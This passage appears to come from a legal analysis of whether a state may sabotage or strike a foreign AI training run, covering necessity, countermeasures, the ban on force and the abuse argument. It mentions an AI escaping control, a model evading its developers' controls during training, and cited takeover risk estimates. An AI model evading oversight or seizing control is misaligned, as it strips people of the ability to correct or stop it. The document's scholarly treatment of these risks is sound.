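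Costa Rica interprets the duty broadly, which would help B. In its view, the duty protects people and property as well as the environment, and covers non-physical harm, including harm done through information technology. If an escaped AI shut down B's power stations, this version of the duty would very likely apply. The Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland and France also regard due diligence in cyberspace as legally binding. In the UN, though, states have agreed only on a voluntary norm that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, which is quite different from having an accident during AI training.

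The low probability of a disaster would not necessarily excuse A. The Institute of International Law (Institut de Droit International, 2025) defined risk to include "a low probability of disastrous impacts" in a resolution on the environment of areas beyond national jurisdiction, such as the high seas. If that definition applied to AI, A would have to take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously.

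But the duty concerns A's conduct. If A examined the company's plans, required tests and supervised the run, it might have met that duty, even if B still thought the project reckless. B's case would be much stronger if it had sent A detailed evidence and A had allowed the run without examining that evidence. The timing of a breach is also disputed. On one reading, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, which would be too late for B. The Court's words on disregarding risks suggest that A can breach the duty earlier, by failing to take care.

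Even if A was careful, it might still owe compensation for harm that followed. According to a United Nations account of the International Law Commission's work, the Commission treated harm from lawful but hazardous activities separately from wrongful acts, and in 2006 it completed principles on who should bear the loss. B could use these principles to seek money after an accident, but not to justify countermeasures, which require a breach by A.

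Even if B proved a breach, it could demand that A assess the risk and supervise the company properly, but not that A stay out of advanced AI for good. The duty hardly helps B if it fears A's dominance rather than an accident, because a neighbour becoming more powerful is not a harm the duty covers.

### The plea of necessity, clause by clause

A state can plead necessity even if A has done nothing wrong. In *The plea of necessity*, Schmitt and a colleague describe it as a further option for states that cannot rely on self-defence or countermeasures. It can also cover action against a private group whose conduct no state is responsible for, so it suits a case about a company.

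In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil that threatened the English coast. After other attempts had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else. No state protested, and governments later agreed a convention for such emergencies. The International Law Commission cites the bombing as an example of necessity. It is an attractive precedent for destroying something dangerous before it causes the worst harm, but the wreck was at sea and already leaking, which distinguishes it from a data centre on A's territory where nothing has yet gone wrong.

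The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment of 1997 concerned a dam project on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed on in 1977. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 and pleaded necessity, mainly because it feared environmental damage. The International Court accepted that the plea exists in customary law, which an arbitral tribunal had doubted a few years before, but found that Hungary did not meet the conditions.

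Those conditions are in Article 25 of the Commission's 2001 articles, under which a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets all of them. The Commission chose this negative wording partly because governments had abused the plea, as Germany notoriously did when it invaded Belgium in 1914.

**"An essential interest"** is the easiest condition for B to meet. The Commission declined to list essential interests in advance, but states have used the plea to protect the environment, the safety of civilians and the existence of the state. An essential interest may also belong to the international community as a whole, and preventing a worldwide disaster would presumably be one.

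**"A grave and imminent peril".** B must establish the peril objectively, and a mere possibility is not enough. The Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already clear that the peril is "certain and inevitable". Imminence therefore depends less on the date than it does in self-defence, and more on how sure B can be. A risk of about one in three, as in the earlier example, is far from certain.

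B could argue that a one-in-three risk of catastrophe is a grave peril, and that nobody would wait for certainty if a dam upstream were that likely to burst. The Commission partly supports this argument, since it accepts that informed experts may disagree and tolerates some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. But engineers can inspect a dam, whereas B's percentages are guesses about a model that does not exist yet. Without evidence that outsiders could check, B would probably fail as Hungary did. A small risk of disaster may therefore require A to take precautions without excusing B for breaking the law.

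**"The only way".** B cannot plead necessity if a lawful alternative exists, such as cooperating with other states or acting through international organisations, even if it is more expensive or less convenient. B would have to share its evidence with A and seriously explore negotiation. In 1893 Russia, fearing that hunters would wipe out a population of fur seals, banned sealing in an area of the high seas just before the season began. It called the ban precautionary and offered Britain talks on a lasting settlement. B could similarly interrupt the training run for a short time and offer to negotiate. The interruption would also have to help avert the danger, and it might not, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and may be able to resume quickly.

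**No serious harm to another state's essential interests.** B's interest must outweigh A's on a reasonable assessment, not just in B's opinion. A would probably argue that its AI industry is an essential interest. A delay of a few weeks might not seriously impair that interest, but destroying the data centre would, and so would any operation that disabled the banks and hospitals renting computers there.

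A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation it breached excludes the plea, expressly or by implication. Certain humanitarian treaties exclude it because their drafters wrote them for emergencies. A treaty on AI could also exclude it.

**No contribution to the situation.** The Court held that Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. Only a substantial contribution defeats the plea. If B has its own project to build superintelligence, A can argue that its company is hurrying only because B is. This is a serious problem for the MAIM proposal, since the states best able to sabotage an advanced training run are likely to be in the race themselves. A state with no such project could easily meet the condition but might lack the skill to carry out the sabotage.

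Even if B met every condition, necessity would excuse its conduct only while the peril lasted, and B might owe compensation for the damage. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded. B is also not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met, though there may be no court with jurisdiction to decide. Canada seized a Spanish fishing vessel on the high seas in 1995, saying it had to act urgently to save fish stocks, but the International Court found that it had no jurisdiction to hear the case.

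### Why necessity probably cannot excuse force

Article 26 of the same articles provides that no excuse, including necessity, covers the breach of a peremptory norm. Most lawyers regard the ban on force as peremptory and conclude that B could not plead necessity for a missile strike. The Commission's commentary gives another reason to reject the plea, namely that the law on force already has its own rules for emergencies, above all self-defence, which the Commission did not intend Article 25 to reopen. The Commission added that Article 25 does not cover humanitarian intervention without Security Council authorisation.

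A minority of lawyers argue that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, so necessity could excuse a smaller use of force. Andreas Laursen goes further and denies that the general ban is peremptory at all, citing the dangers of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction since 2001. *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force* presents it as only arguable that the International Court has endorsed the majority view. States have occasionally pleaded necessity for military action, as Belgium did over its intervention in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not discuss the Belgian plea as such.

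Even under the minority view, a missile strike might count as aggression, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition includes bombarding another state's territory. The view would help B more with a cyber operation that wrecked some chips and hurt nobody. Even then, B would have to meet every condition of Article 25 and answer the Commission's point that the law on force has its own emergency rules.

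There is also a policy argument for preferring excuses to exceptions, which Vidmar makes in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility* by comparison with speed limits. Drivers may disobey a limit with built-in exceptions more widely than a strict limit whose breach a court may excuse after weighing the circumstances. Vidmar therefore favours a strong general rule that catches more violators, with their excuses considered case by case. The comparison assumes that somebody will consider the excuses, as a court would for a speeding driver, but a state that hacks or bombs a data centre often cannot be brought before a court.

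### Governments that accept necessity in cyberspace

According to the Council of Europe, 35 states and two international organisations have published views on how international law applies to information technology. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity* quotes eight governments that accept the plea for cyber operations or leave it open: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland.

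The Dutch and German statements are the most detailed. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. It says the damage need not have happened yet but must be imminent and "objectively verifiable", and that a state need not know exactly who caused the threat. Germany says that protecting citizens against serious physical harm is always an essential interest, and that the more important the interest, the less grave the peril has to be. Both states and the Czech Republic agree that the damage need not be physical.

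In some conditions, Norway would allow a state under cyberattack to disrupt the attacker's operation on computers in a third country, even if this violated that country's sovereignty. Of the eight, Norway's position comes closest to letting B act against computers in A without blaming A's government. France does not rule out pleading necessity against a serious and imminent cyber danger, as long as the response stays peaceful. Japan only refers to Article 25, Switzerland says the exception may apply, and Sweden expects it to be available only rarely.

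All eight statements were written with hostile cyber operations in mind, and none of the quoted passages mentions AI training. Applying them to a training run would mean treating a company's research as an attack already in progress. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, finds that more states now accept the plea but that several doctrinal questions remain unresolved. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an article critical of the plea's use in cyberspace, warns of misperception and escalation. Those risks apply here too, because if A found B's code in its largest data centre, A might not be able to tell whether the code was meant only to stop a dangerous training run or was the first stage of a wider attack.

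### What State B could lawfully do

| B's action | Is it force? | Other rules at stake | B's best legal argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling chips to the company | No | Perhaps a trade treaty | Usually needs none |
| Secretly poison the training data | Very unlikely | Sovereignty, on some views; non-intervention if B means to dictate A's policy | It breaks no rule |
| Lock the training software for a month | Probably not | Sovereignty, on most views; perhaps non-intervention | Countermeasure if A ignored the risk; otherwise necessity |
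| Destroy the chips with malware | Probably | The ban on force | Self-defence; necessity only on the minority view |
| Hit the data centre with missiles | Yes | The ban on force and the law of armed conflict | Self-defence or Security Council authorisation |

The first row is an example of retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. It is the safest course legally, but it may do little if the company already has its chips.

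Locking the software is the most defensible way to stop the run. B could confine the operation to the training system, leave the banks and hospitals alone, and restore access once A agreed to examine the risk. B could call this a countermeasure if A had ignored its warnings and if the duty to prevent harm extends to AI. Necessity would be a weaker argument six months before the run, while there is still time to talk. It would be stronger if the model had begun to evade its developers' controls during training and A refused to intervene, because B could then point to an observable danger.

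All of this assumes that B fears an accident. If B instead fears A's dominance, A's careful supervision of the company does not address that fear, and the peril depends on what a future government of A may decide. B would also find it hard to deny that it was interfering with A's political choices. Apart from retorsion, B could rely only on the disputed view that well-hidden sabotage breaks no rule, which is harder to defend once A discovers the sabotage and B has to explain its purpose.

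## The argument that exceptions invite abuse

A government that cannot justify a strike under present law might ask other states to change the law. The usual reason for refusing is that states would misuse any new exception to the ban on force, either as a pretext or by mistake. Lawyers developed this abuse argument mainly in the debate over humanitarian intervention, the use of force in another state, without its consent, to stop mass atrocities there. Most states have rejected an exception for humanitarian intervention, even though few exceptions could have a more sympathetic purpose.

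### From the Corfu Channel to the High-level Panel

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent. Britain told the International Court of Justice that it had needed the mines as evidence, and that the sweep had not threatened Albania's territorial integrity or political independence.

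In its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 the Court held Albania responsible for the explosions but rejected Britain's defence of the sweep. It called the right that Britain claimed "the manifestation of a policy of force", which had led to "most serious abuses" in the past. Such a policy had no place in international law, whatever the defects of international organisation. The Court added that the right would by its nature belong to the most powerful states. Rogers, in *Humanitarian Intervention and International Law*, takes the judgment to reject the idea that Article 2(4) permits force that leaves a state's territory and independence intact.

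The worry is much older than the Court. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius defended war on behalf of another ruler's oppressed subjects, but granted that greedy states would use the idea as a cover. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf replied later that century that anyone might then make war on anyone "upon such a Pretence" (quoted in Bhuta 2001, *Paved with Good Intentions*). He also objected that the rescuer might only cause two wars instead of one.

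Louis Henkin, who also opposed self-defence before an attack, gave the best-known modern version of this argument in 1979. He wrote that humanitarian intervention "can too readily be used as the occasion or pretext for aggression". The British Foreign Office reached the same conclusion in a 1986 paper. *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (Goodman, 2006) reports that more than 133 states, with about 80 per cent of the world's people, rejected a legal right of humanitarian intervention in the early 2000s.

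In 2004 the UN's High-level Panel applied the argument to states that want to use preventive force without the Security Council's approval. It thought the risk to world order too great, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

These warnings combine four predictions: that states would use the exception as a pretext, that honest states would make mistakes, that rivals would copy the precedent, and that the rule would become less clear. Each needs its own evidence, and a remedy for one may not address another. A good-faith requirement, for example, would not stop a government that sincerely believes something false.

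### Pretexts

In September 1938 Hitler wrote to the British prime minister about the treatment of Germans in Czechoslovakia, while preparing to take the part of the country where most of them lived. The French judge at Nuremberg later recalled that Hitler had accused the Czechs and the Poles of crimes against humanity whenever he wanted their land.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is the clearest recent case. President Putin said he was protecting the people of the Donbas region from genocide. He also invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter, citing requests for help from two breakaway republics that Russia had recognised three days earlier. He accused Ukraine of seeking nuclear weapons as well. On 16 March the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence of the alleged genocide and ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its operations. In September Russia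 declared that it had annexed four Ukrainian regions, which went beyond its stated aim of protecting civilians.

Russia's conduct shows that an aggressor will combine whatever justifications are available, including protection from atrocities and from a dangerous weapon. But Russia invoked both even though most states recognise neither as a separate exception to the ban on force, so the case does not show that recognising them would have made the invasion more likely.

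### Mistakes

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Both based their legal case on earlier Security Council resolutions, and the United States also spoke of defending itself. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time they left, shortly before the war. After the invasion, an American-led search team also found none and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991.

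People still dispute whether the claims about Iraq's weapons were an error or a pretext, and they were probably some of each. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about those weapons. A British inquiry found in 2016 that the government had presented its intelligence with unjustified certainty. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan goes further, writing in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that there was no good reason to suppose the weapons existed. A legal test of sincerity would be hard to apply to a government that believes in a threat, leaves out the doubts when it makes its case, and has other reasons for wanting the war.

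The United States had already faced a smaller dispute of this kind. In August 1998, after bombings at two of its embassies in Africa, it fired missiles at targets in Afghanistan and Sudan and claimed self-defence. The Sudanese target was a pharmaceutical factory that American officials believed was making an ingredient of nerve gas. Outsiders soon questioned the evidence, and American officials were still arguing over it a year later.

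McMahan expects states to make such mistakes more often than individuals do. A person may learn a known enemy's intentions by overhearing him or reading his diary, but a state's conduct is harder to predict because it depends on many officials with conflicting aims and pressures. He invites readers to count how many of last year's newspaper predictions about governments came true.

### Copied precedents

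NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, without Security Council authorisation, to stop the government's repression of ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Several members tried to prevent the campaign from becoming a precedent. *Just War or Just Peace?* (Chesterman, 2000) reports that Germany approved NATO's threats in October 1998 on condition that they not set a precedent. Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, called Kosovo a unique situation.

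These disclaimers did not stop Russia from using the precedent. It alleged genocide against South Ossetians when it fought Georgia in 2008, cited Kosovo's independence when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and recalled the bombing of Belgrade in the speech that announced the 2022 invasion. It is hard to show that Russia would have acted differently if NATO had stayed out of Kosovo, since Moscow had invaded neighbours long before 1999. But the precedent gave Russia an answer to Western criticism, which probably made that criticism less effective.

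Britain's reuse of its own justifications is firmer evidence that precedents spread. Chesterman traces its language about averting a "humanitarian catastrophe" in Kosovo to its defence of the no-fly zones over Iraq earlier in the 1990s. Those zones had no established legal basis. Britain used similar language again when it bombed Syria in 2018.

The problem is worse for preventive force because the reasons for it apply to so many states. McMahan lists three main claims that the United States made against Iraq: that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars, and made threats. Critics pointed out that all three were also true of the United States. American officials could answer that their threats were just, but citizens of most countries think the same about their country's threats.

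### A less clear rule

Supporters of humanitarian intervention usually propose conditions to keep it narrow. Chesterman finds five that recur in the literature:

- The abuses must be severe and immediate.
- No realistic peaceful alternative may remain.
- Collective action must have failed.
- The force must be no more than necessary and likely to do more good than harm.
- The intervening state should have little interest of its own at stake.

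None of the interventions Chesterman studied met all five. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, offered five tests of his own during the Kosovo campaign, including whether national interests *were* involved. Some conditions in the literature are looser still, such as one writer's suggestion that an invasion is lawful if the local people throw flowers at the troops.

Someone has to apply words such as "severe" and "realistic", and usually no court can. The American lawyer Jane Stromseth favours gradual acceptance of humanitarian intervention but opposes writing it into law soon, because an exception with criteria would give determined states another legal argument. This part of the abuse argument rests more on reasoning than on observed cases. The present law is also unclear, as the dispute over imminence shows, so a new exception would add to the existing uncertainty.

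### Two replies

Rogers points out that the potential for abuse is no reason to deny that a right exists. Grotius made the same point when he observed that pirates also sail the sea. This is logically correct, because if states had accepted a right of humanitarian intervention, it would be law however often they misused it. But most states have refused to accept one, partly because they fear abuse, and that fear can be a good reason not to create a new right.

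The other reply is that states already abuse the right of self-defence, as Russia did in 2022, yet nobody proposes to abolish it. This shows that some risk of abuse is tolerable if the right is valuable enough. Hardly any government would give up the right to resist an invasion, whereas states have lived without a right of humanitarian intervention, though some populations have suffered terribly as a result. The disagreement therefore depends on how many bad wars an exception would add and how many good actions the ban now prevents, both of which are hard to measure.

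Chesterman thinks the ban prevents almost no humanitarian interventions. He argues that governments stayed out of Rwanda during the 1994 genocide because they had seen a dead American soldier dragged through the streets in Somalia, not because they feared breaking the law. He also expects a new right to intervene to produce more interventions in bad faith. These two views are in some tension, because if legal condemnation does not hold back a government that wants to rescue people, it is unclear why it would hold back one that wants to conquer them. Chesterman could answer that an aggressor gains more from a legal excuse, because it has more to hide and needs other states to stay out of the way. That is plausible, but his cases do not establish it.

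### Goodman's argument that legalisation would restrain states

The American law professor Ryan Goodman accepts that states look for pretexts, but argues that legalising humanitarian intervention might reduce the number of wars they start. The abuse argument assumes that a government first decides on war and then picks an excuse, which has no further effect on what it does. Goodman thinks the excuse changes what happens next. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

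1. Wars usually grow out of disputes that escalate in stages, so there is time between the first threat and the decision to fight.
2. Governments almost always feel a need to justify force in terms that other states accept. If humanitarian intervention were lawful, some with other motives would use it as their justification.
3. The justification affects politics at home. Officials and voters come to believe it, and leaders find themselves bound by what they have said. Political scientists call this blowback.
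4. Disputes over territory are much more likely to end in war than disputes over another state's government or policies. Moving a dispute away from territory should therefore make war less likely.

For the last step Goodman relies on research into international disputes between 1816 and 1992 in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. The researchers classified each dispute by what the state seeking change openly demanded, and estimated the probability that it would lead to war:

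| Parties | Territory | Policy | Government of the other state | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two major powers | 42% | 18% | 6% | 25% |
| A major and a minor power | 48% | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| Two minor powers | 24% | 5% | 13% (not statistically significant) | 15% |

Territorial disputes are clearly the most dangerous, but the figures support Goodman's argument less than they seem to. Humanitarian intervention usually involves a major power acting against a minor one. In the table's row for such disputes, the risk of war is much lower when the demand concerns the other state's government than when it concerns territory, but slightly higher than when it concerns policy. Modern aggressors seldom admit to wanting land and usually claim self-defence instead. The table does not show that a humanitarian justification would carry less risk of war than a claim of self-defence. Calling a demand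 humanitarian also does not stop a state from wanting territory.

Goodman answers that last point with blowback, meaning that a government may come to act on the motive it professes. But some of the historical examples he takes from the political scientist Jack Snyder suggest the opposite, because in them leaders' rhetoric made compromise harder. Lord Palmerston, the nineteenth-century British statesman, could tell his own rhetoric from reality, but many of his supporters could not, and he pressed his peace negotiators not to make concessions. In Germany before the First World War, enthusiasts for a larger navy were appalled at their government's weakness in a crisis over Morocco. An accusation of genocide might also make compromise harder, because few governments could tell their voters that they had struck a bargain with the perpetrators.

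Kosovo fits Goodman's theory better, since NATO settled for less than it had first demanded. The agreement that ended the bombing gave the UN final authority over the province, which gave Russia a veto. It left out the referendum on Kosovo's future that the Western proposal had contained, and it allowed NATO troops to move freely in Kosovo but not in the rest of Yugoslavia. Chesterman instead takes these concessions to suggest that NATO might have reached a compromise without a war.

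Goodman points out that before the invasion of Iraq the main public case for war concerned weapons and terrorism, and that only small minorities in polls would have supported a war to free the Iraqi people. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, had also advised that he saw no humanitarian basis for the war. Some of the war's defenders did call it humanitarian, which might seem to count against Goodman. In the Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), a published debate, the philosopher Fernando Tesón argued that what mattered was removing a dictator. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, replied that such claims had given humanitarian intervention a bad name. Goodman's evidence is a fair defence of humanitarian intervention, but it weakens the case for an exception for dangerous technology, because the justification that won public support was the weapons programme.

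Goodman calls his inferences speculative. The researchers had no separate category for humanitarian disputes, and they classified Kosovo mainly as a dispute over policy. His argument does show that what matters is whether more or fewer wars follow, not the number of pretexts. He also identifies a problem for critics who say that some leaders will fight whatever the law permits. If they are right, a new exception would not cause those leaders' wars.

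### Kosovo and "illegal but legitimate"

Many lawyers would rather keep the ban intact and forgive an occasional breach. Oscar Schachter, an American international lawyer, thought that states would probably pardon the use of force to rescue people if the need was evident and the humanitarian intention clear. He thought it better to acquiesce in a violation than to adopt a principle that would "open a wide gap in the barrier" against force. This position is usually called "illegal but legitimate", after the judgment that an independent commission made in 2000 about NATO's campaign in Kosovo.

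In 1999, a draft Security Council resolution condemning NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia won only three of fifteen votes, and the Council later endorsed the settlement. Most states still continued to reject any general right to intervene. Shortly before the campaign, the German lawyer Bruno Simma wrote that "only a thin red line" separated NATO's threats of force from legality, and urged that they remain an exception.

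Ian Brownlie compared this approach with the way many legal systems treat mercy killing. A father who ends the life of a gravely ill child may escape prison, but the law still forbids what he did. States that break the law may likewise receive only nominal penalties. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the Court declared that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty and imposed nothing further. After Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, from Argentina in 1960, Israel did not have to return him, and the two governments issued a statement declaring the matter settled.

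The comparison is flawed because a domestic prosecutor or judge who shows leniency works within a legal system and can treat like cases alike, whereas states forgive one another as they please. Chesterman worries that international leniency amounts to giving up responsibility for a whole class of cases, though he still prefers it to creating a new right. States may also forgive an ally more readily than a state with a good cause, and several governments' mild response to the 2026 war on Iran had little to do with how narrow or necessary the attack was.

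The commission on Kosovo saw another danger in its own formula. It warned that a lasting gap between what the law permits and what respectable governments approve "seriously erodes" the ban, because people learn that good states ignore it. A related objection is that an excuse for rare cases works only if they stay rare. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, asks in *Humanitarian Intervention* whether the world can live with interventions that happen regularly while nobody formally justifies them in law.

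A state that expects condemnation and needs forgiveness has more reason to gather evidence, limit its force and stop early than a state that expects to be within its rights. This is an advantage of the middle position, though supporters of a legal exception would rather have conditions that bind in advance. The advantage depends on condemnation being a serious possibility, so it is much smaller when the state can veto any resolution against itself and its allies are afraid to criticise it.

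### Heller's doubts and the British position

Refusing the exception does little harm if there are hardly any genuine rescues. Heller, in *The Myth of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that states almost never intervene mainly to save foreigners, and that their interventions usually make things worse. He looks at both the reasons a state gave and the situation on the ground, because a genuine rescuer may plead self-defence for legal safety and an aggressor may claim to be rescuing people.

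Defenders of humanitarian intervention most often cite three cases from the 1970s, and Heller finds other motives in all of them. India invaded East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, largely to stop a flood of refugees and extend its influence. Tanzania wanted a friendlier government in Uganda. Vietnam had ambitions in Cambodia and was responding to attacks across its border. For later cases, Heller draws on a study by Andreas Krieg, who judged only three of nine interventions between 1991 and 2003 primarily humanitarian. The Security Council had authorised two of those, in Somalia and East Timor. The third, the 1991 operation to protect Iraq's Kurds, went ahead without its authorisation, but the intervening states also wanted to spare Turkey a refugee crisis.

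Heller is just as critical of the results. In the three months after NATO started bombing, Serb forces killed nearly 10,000 civilians in Kosovo, five times as many as before. About 1.4 million people fled or lost their homes. The prospect of rescue may also have encouraged Kosovo's rebels to provoke the violence that would bring NATO in.

His argument about motives proves less than he suggests. India, Tanzania and Vietnam also had selfish aims, but those aims left the people they saved no worse off, and Chesterman says their interventions are now widely seen as having turned out well. A rule requiring pure motives would have excluded all three. The evidence on results matters more, but it depends on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Chesterman thinks foreign troops sent to Rwanda in April 1994 would probably have saved tens of thousands of lives, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

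By Heller's count, only the United Kingdom and Denmark have specifically endorsed the legality of humanitarian intervention without Security Council authorisation. The British position reverses that of the 1986 paper. In 1998 a minister told Parliament that international law contained no general doctrine of humanitarian necessity, but that limited force could be justified in exceptional cases when it was the only way to avert an "immediate and overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". By the April 2018 strikes on Syria, which followed a suspected chemical attack near Damascus, the government had turned this into a legal test with three conditions. The international community as a whole must generally accept that there is convincing evidence of extreme and large-scale distress. There must be no practicable alternative to force, and the force must be necessary, proportionate, and strictly limited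 in time and scope.

The first of these conditions is a serious attempt to answer the abuse argument, because it requires more than the attacker's own belief. But Britain decided for itself whether the world accepted the evidence, so the safeguard depended on the state it was supposed to restrain. Heller also doubts that Britain's aim was mainly humanitarian. He cites Marko Milanovic's observation that a government concerned chiefly with Syrian civilians would have supported a much larger operation, and he notes that at least 12,000 civilians died after the strikes.

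### Just in principle, dangerous as a rule

An act can be morally right even if a law permitting it would be a bad law. Philosophers often explain this with a distinction described in *Humanitarian Intervention* (Holzgrefe and Keohane, 2003). An act can be judged by its own consequences or by what would happen if people generally adopted the rule behind it. The abuse argument uses the second test, so it can be sound even if some particular strike would save many lives.

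McMahan begins his case for preventive war with a single act of self-defence. All self-defence is preventive, he argues, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. An attack in progress matters largely as evidence that more harm is coming, and other evidence could sometimes be as good. He imagines a patient who knows that an illness will soon paralyse him for a time. An old enemy has written in a diary of a plan to kill him while he is paralysed. The police do not believe the patient, and he cannot get treatment anywhere else. McMahan thinks the patient may kill the enemy now if nothing else will save him, even though no attack is imminent.

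Strong evidence of future harm does not justify an attack unless the people attacked have also done something that makes them liable to it. McMahan contrasts the enemy with a five-year-old child whose genes make it almost certain that he will become a serial killer. Society might have to confine the child, but it would be wronging him and would owe him compensation. The enemy has already made himself responsible for a danger by planning a murder. A state could do the same by planning an unjust attack, or by acquiring weapons it had promised to give up.

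McMahan's example of a justified strike is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq had never made peace with Israel, and an official Iraqi newspaper had said the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". McMahan also accepts Israel's claim that it had to act before the reactor was running. He grants that the raid was illegal but thinks the moral case for it was very strong, partly because he believes it caused no casualties. The raid reportedly killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, which undercuts that reason but doesn't settle the moral question.

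A full preventive war is much harder to justify. Its victims would mostly be soldiers who know nothing of their leaders' plans. Many would be conscripts, and some would have left the army before any attack took place. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely in practice. He thinks even a well-drafted doctrine would be "regularly misapplied", because nearly every country believes that its own threats are just and its enemies' are not.

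The American philosopher David Luban agreed in a 2004 article that a general right of preventive war would be too dangerous, because rivals would rush to strike first. But he was willing to consider a narrower right against "rogue states", which he identified by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to do harm. This restriction would protect many ordinary rivals from attack, and a past record is easier to check than a prediction. However, someone must still decide which states are rogues, and a government that wants a war is likely to call its enemy one.

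## Whether the abuse argument applies to AI training runs

An exception for AI might let a state use the least force needed to disable a training run abroad if the state judged for itself that the run threatened a catastrophe and that nothing else would stop it. The abuse argument predicts pretexts, mistakes, copied precedents and a less clear rule. These predictions come mostly from the debate over humanitarian intervention, and a data centre is a very different target from a government that is killing its own people.

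| Feature | Humanitarian intervention | Strike on a nuclear facility | Strike on a large training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An army or a government | A few plants, some underground | A few very large data centres, at least for now |
| Need to hold territory | Often | None | None |
| What outsiders can see | Killings and refugees | Buildings and, with inspectors, nuclear material | Buildings and power use, but not how the model will behave |
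| Harm if nobody acts | Grave and already happening | Possible later | Possible later, perhaps irreversible |
| Attacker's own gain | Varies | A rival without the bomb | A rival set back in a technology that both want |
| Usual owner of the target | A weaker state | A state without nuclear weapons | For the largest sites, a nuclear power |

An exception is easier to defend for AI training runs because there are few targets, an attacker need not occupy territory, and the harm could be irreversible. But the attacker also stands to gain, proof is difficult, and the owners have nuclear weapons, which all count against an exception.

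### A small and visible target

A government that claims to be rescuing people can use that claim to justify sending an army to the capital and keeping it there. Claiming only to be stopping a training run would not justify this, because the work is done when the machines stop, and a cyber operation might stop them without soldiers crossing the border. If the government went on to bomb ministries or occupy a province, other states could see that it was doing more than stopping a training run.

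It is also hard to make a convincing false claim that a large data centre exists. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in a research group's public directory of data centres, uses satellite images to follow construction at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The analysts judged that one building was running by June 2025 because coloured streaks in the image showed its cooling fans turning. Parked cars helped them reach the same conclusion about another building in May 2026. They estimate that the campus draws 170 megawatts for its computers and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. A government with its own spy satellites could presumably learn more.

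But spinning fans do not show what the computers are working on. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, infer from Huawei's documents that much of the campus specialises in training and running large models, but they think it probably serves many other users too. An attacker could therefore prove that the site existed but be wrong about what training run, if any, was taking place there.

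One strike might also achieve little. Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites, but it has only about 3 per cent of the country's AI computing power if the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is right. ChinaTalk used two separate methods and got nearly the same total from each, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It trusts the figure only to within an order of magnitude, because outsiders don't know how many chips Chinese companies have smuggled in or use remotely in other countries. Remote use also creates a problem for an exception, because the data centre an attacker wanted to disable might be in a country uninvolved in the dispute.

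An attack on a narrow target can also still lead to a wider war, as the 2026 attack on Iran showed. An exception for training runs could state its limits more clearly than any justification the attackers gave then, but if each state applied the rule for itself, the attacker would also decide whether it had stayed within those limits.

### Harm that nobody could reverse

A stronger argument for an exception rests on what might happen if everyone obeyed the ban. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Paul Christiano is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

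The case against legalising humanitarian intervention depends on the world being able to survive its mistakes. After governments failed to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994, they could at least study the failure and act sooner elsewhere. If an AI took control from humanity, nobody could revise the law afterwards. A rule that leads to ten unnecessary strikes might therefore be better than one that prevents the strike needed to stop the AI.

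Christiano's risk figure describes a world in which everybody builds AI as fast as possible. The risk from a single company's run must be lower, perhaps far lower, so the figure does not show that a strike on any particular run would prevent a catastrophe. Stopping the run might also leave most of the danger in place, because other developers would continue. Christiano recommends slowing down, with shared safety standards and international coordination, and he explains in his lectures why shutting down an escaped AI is harder than it sounds.

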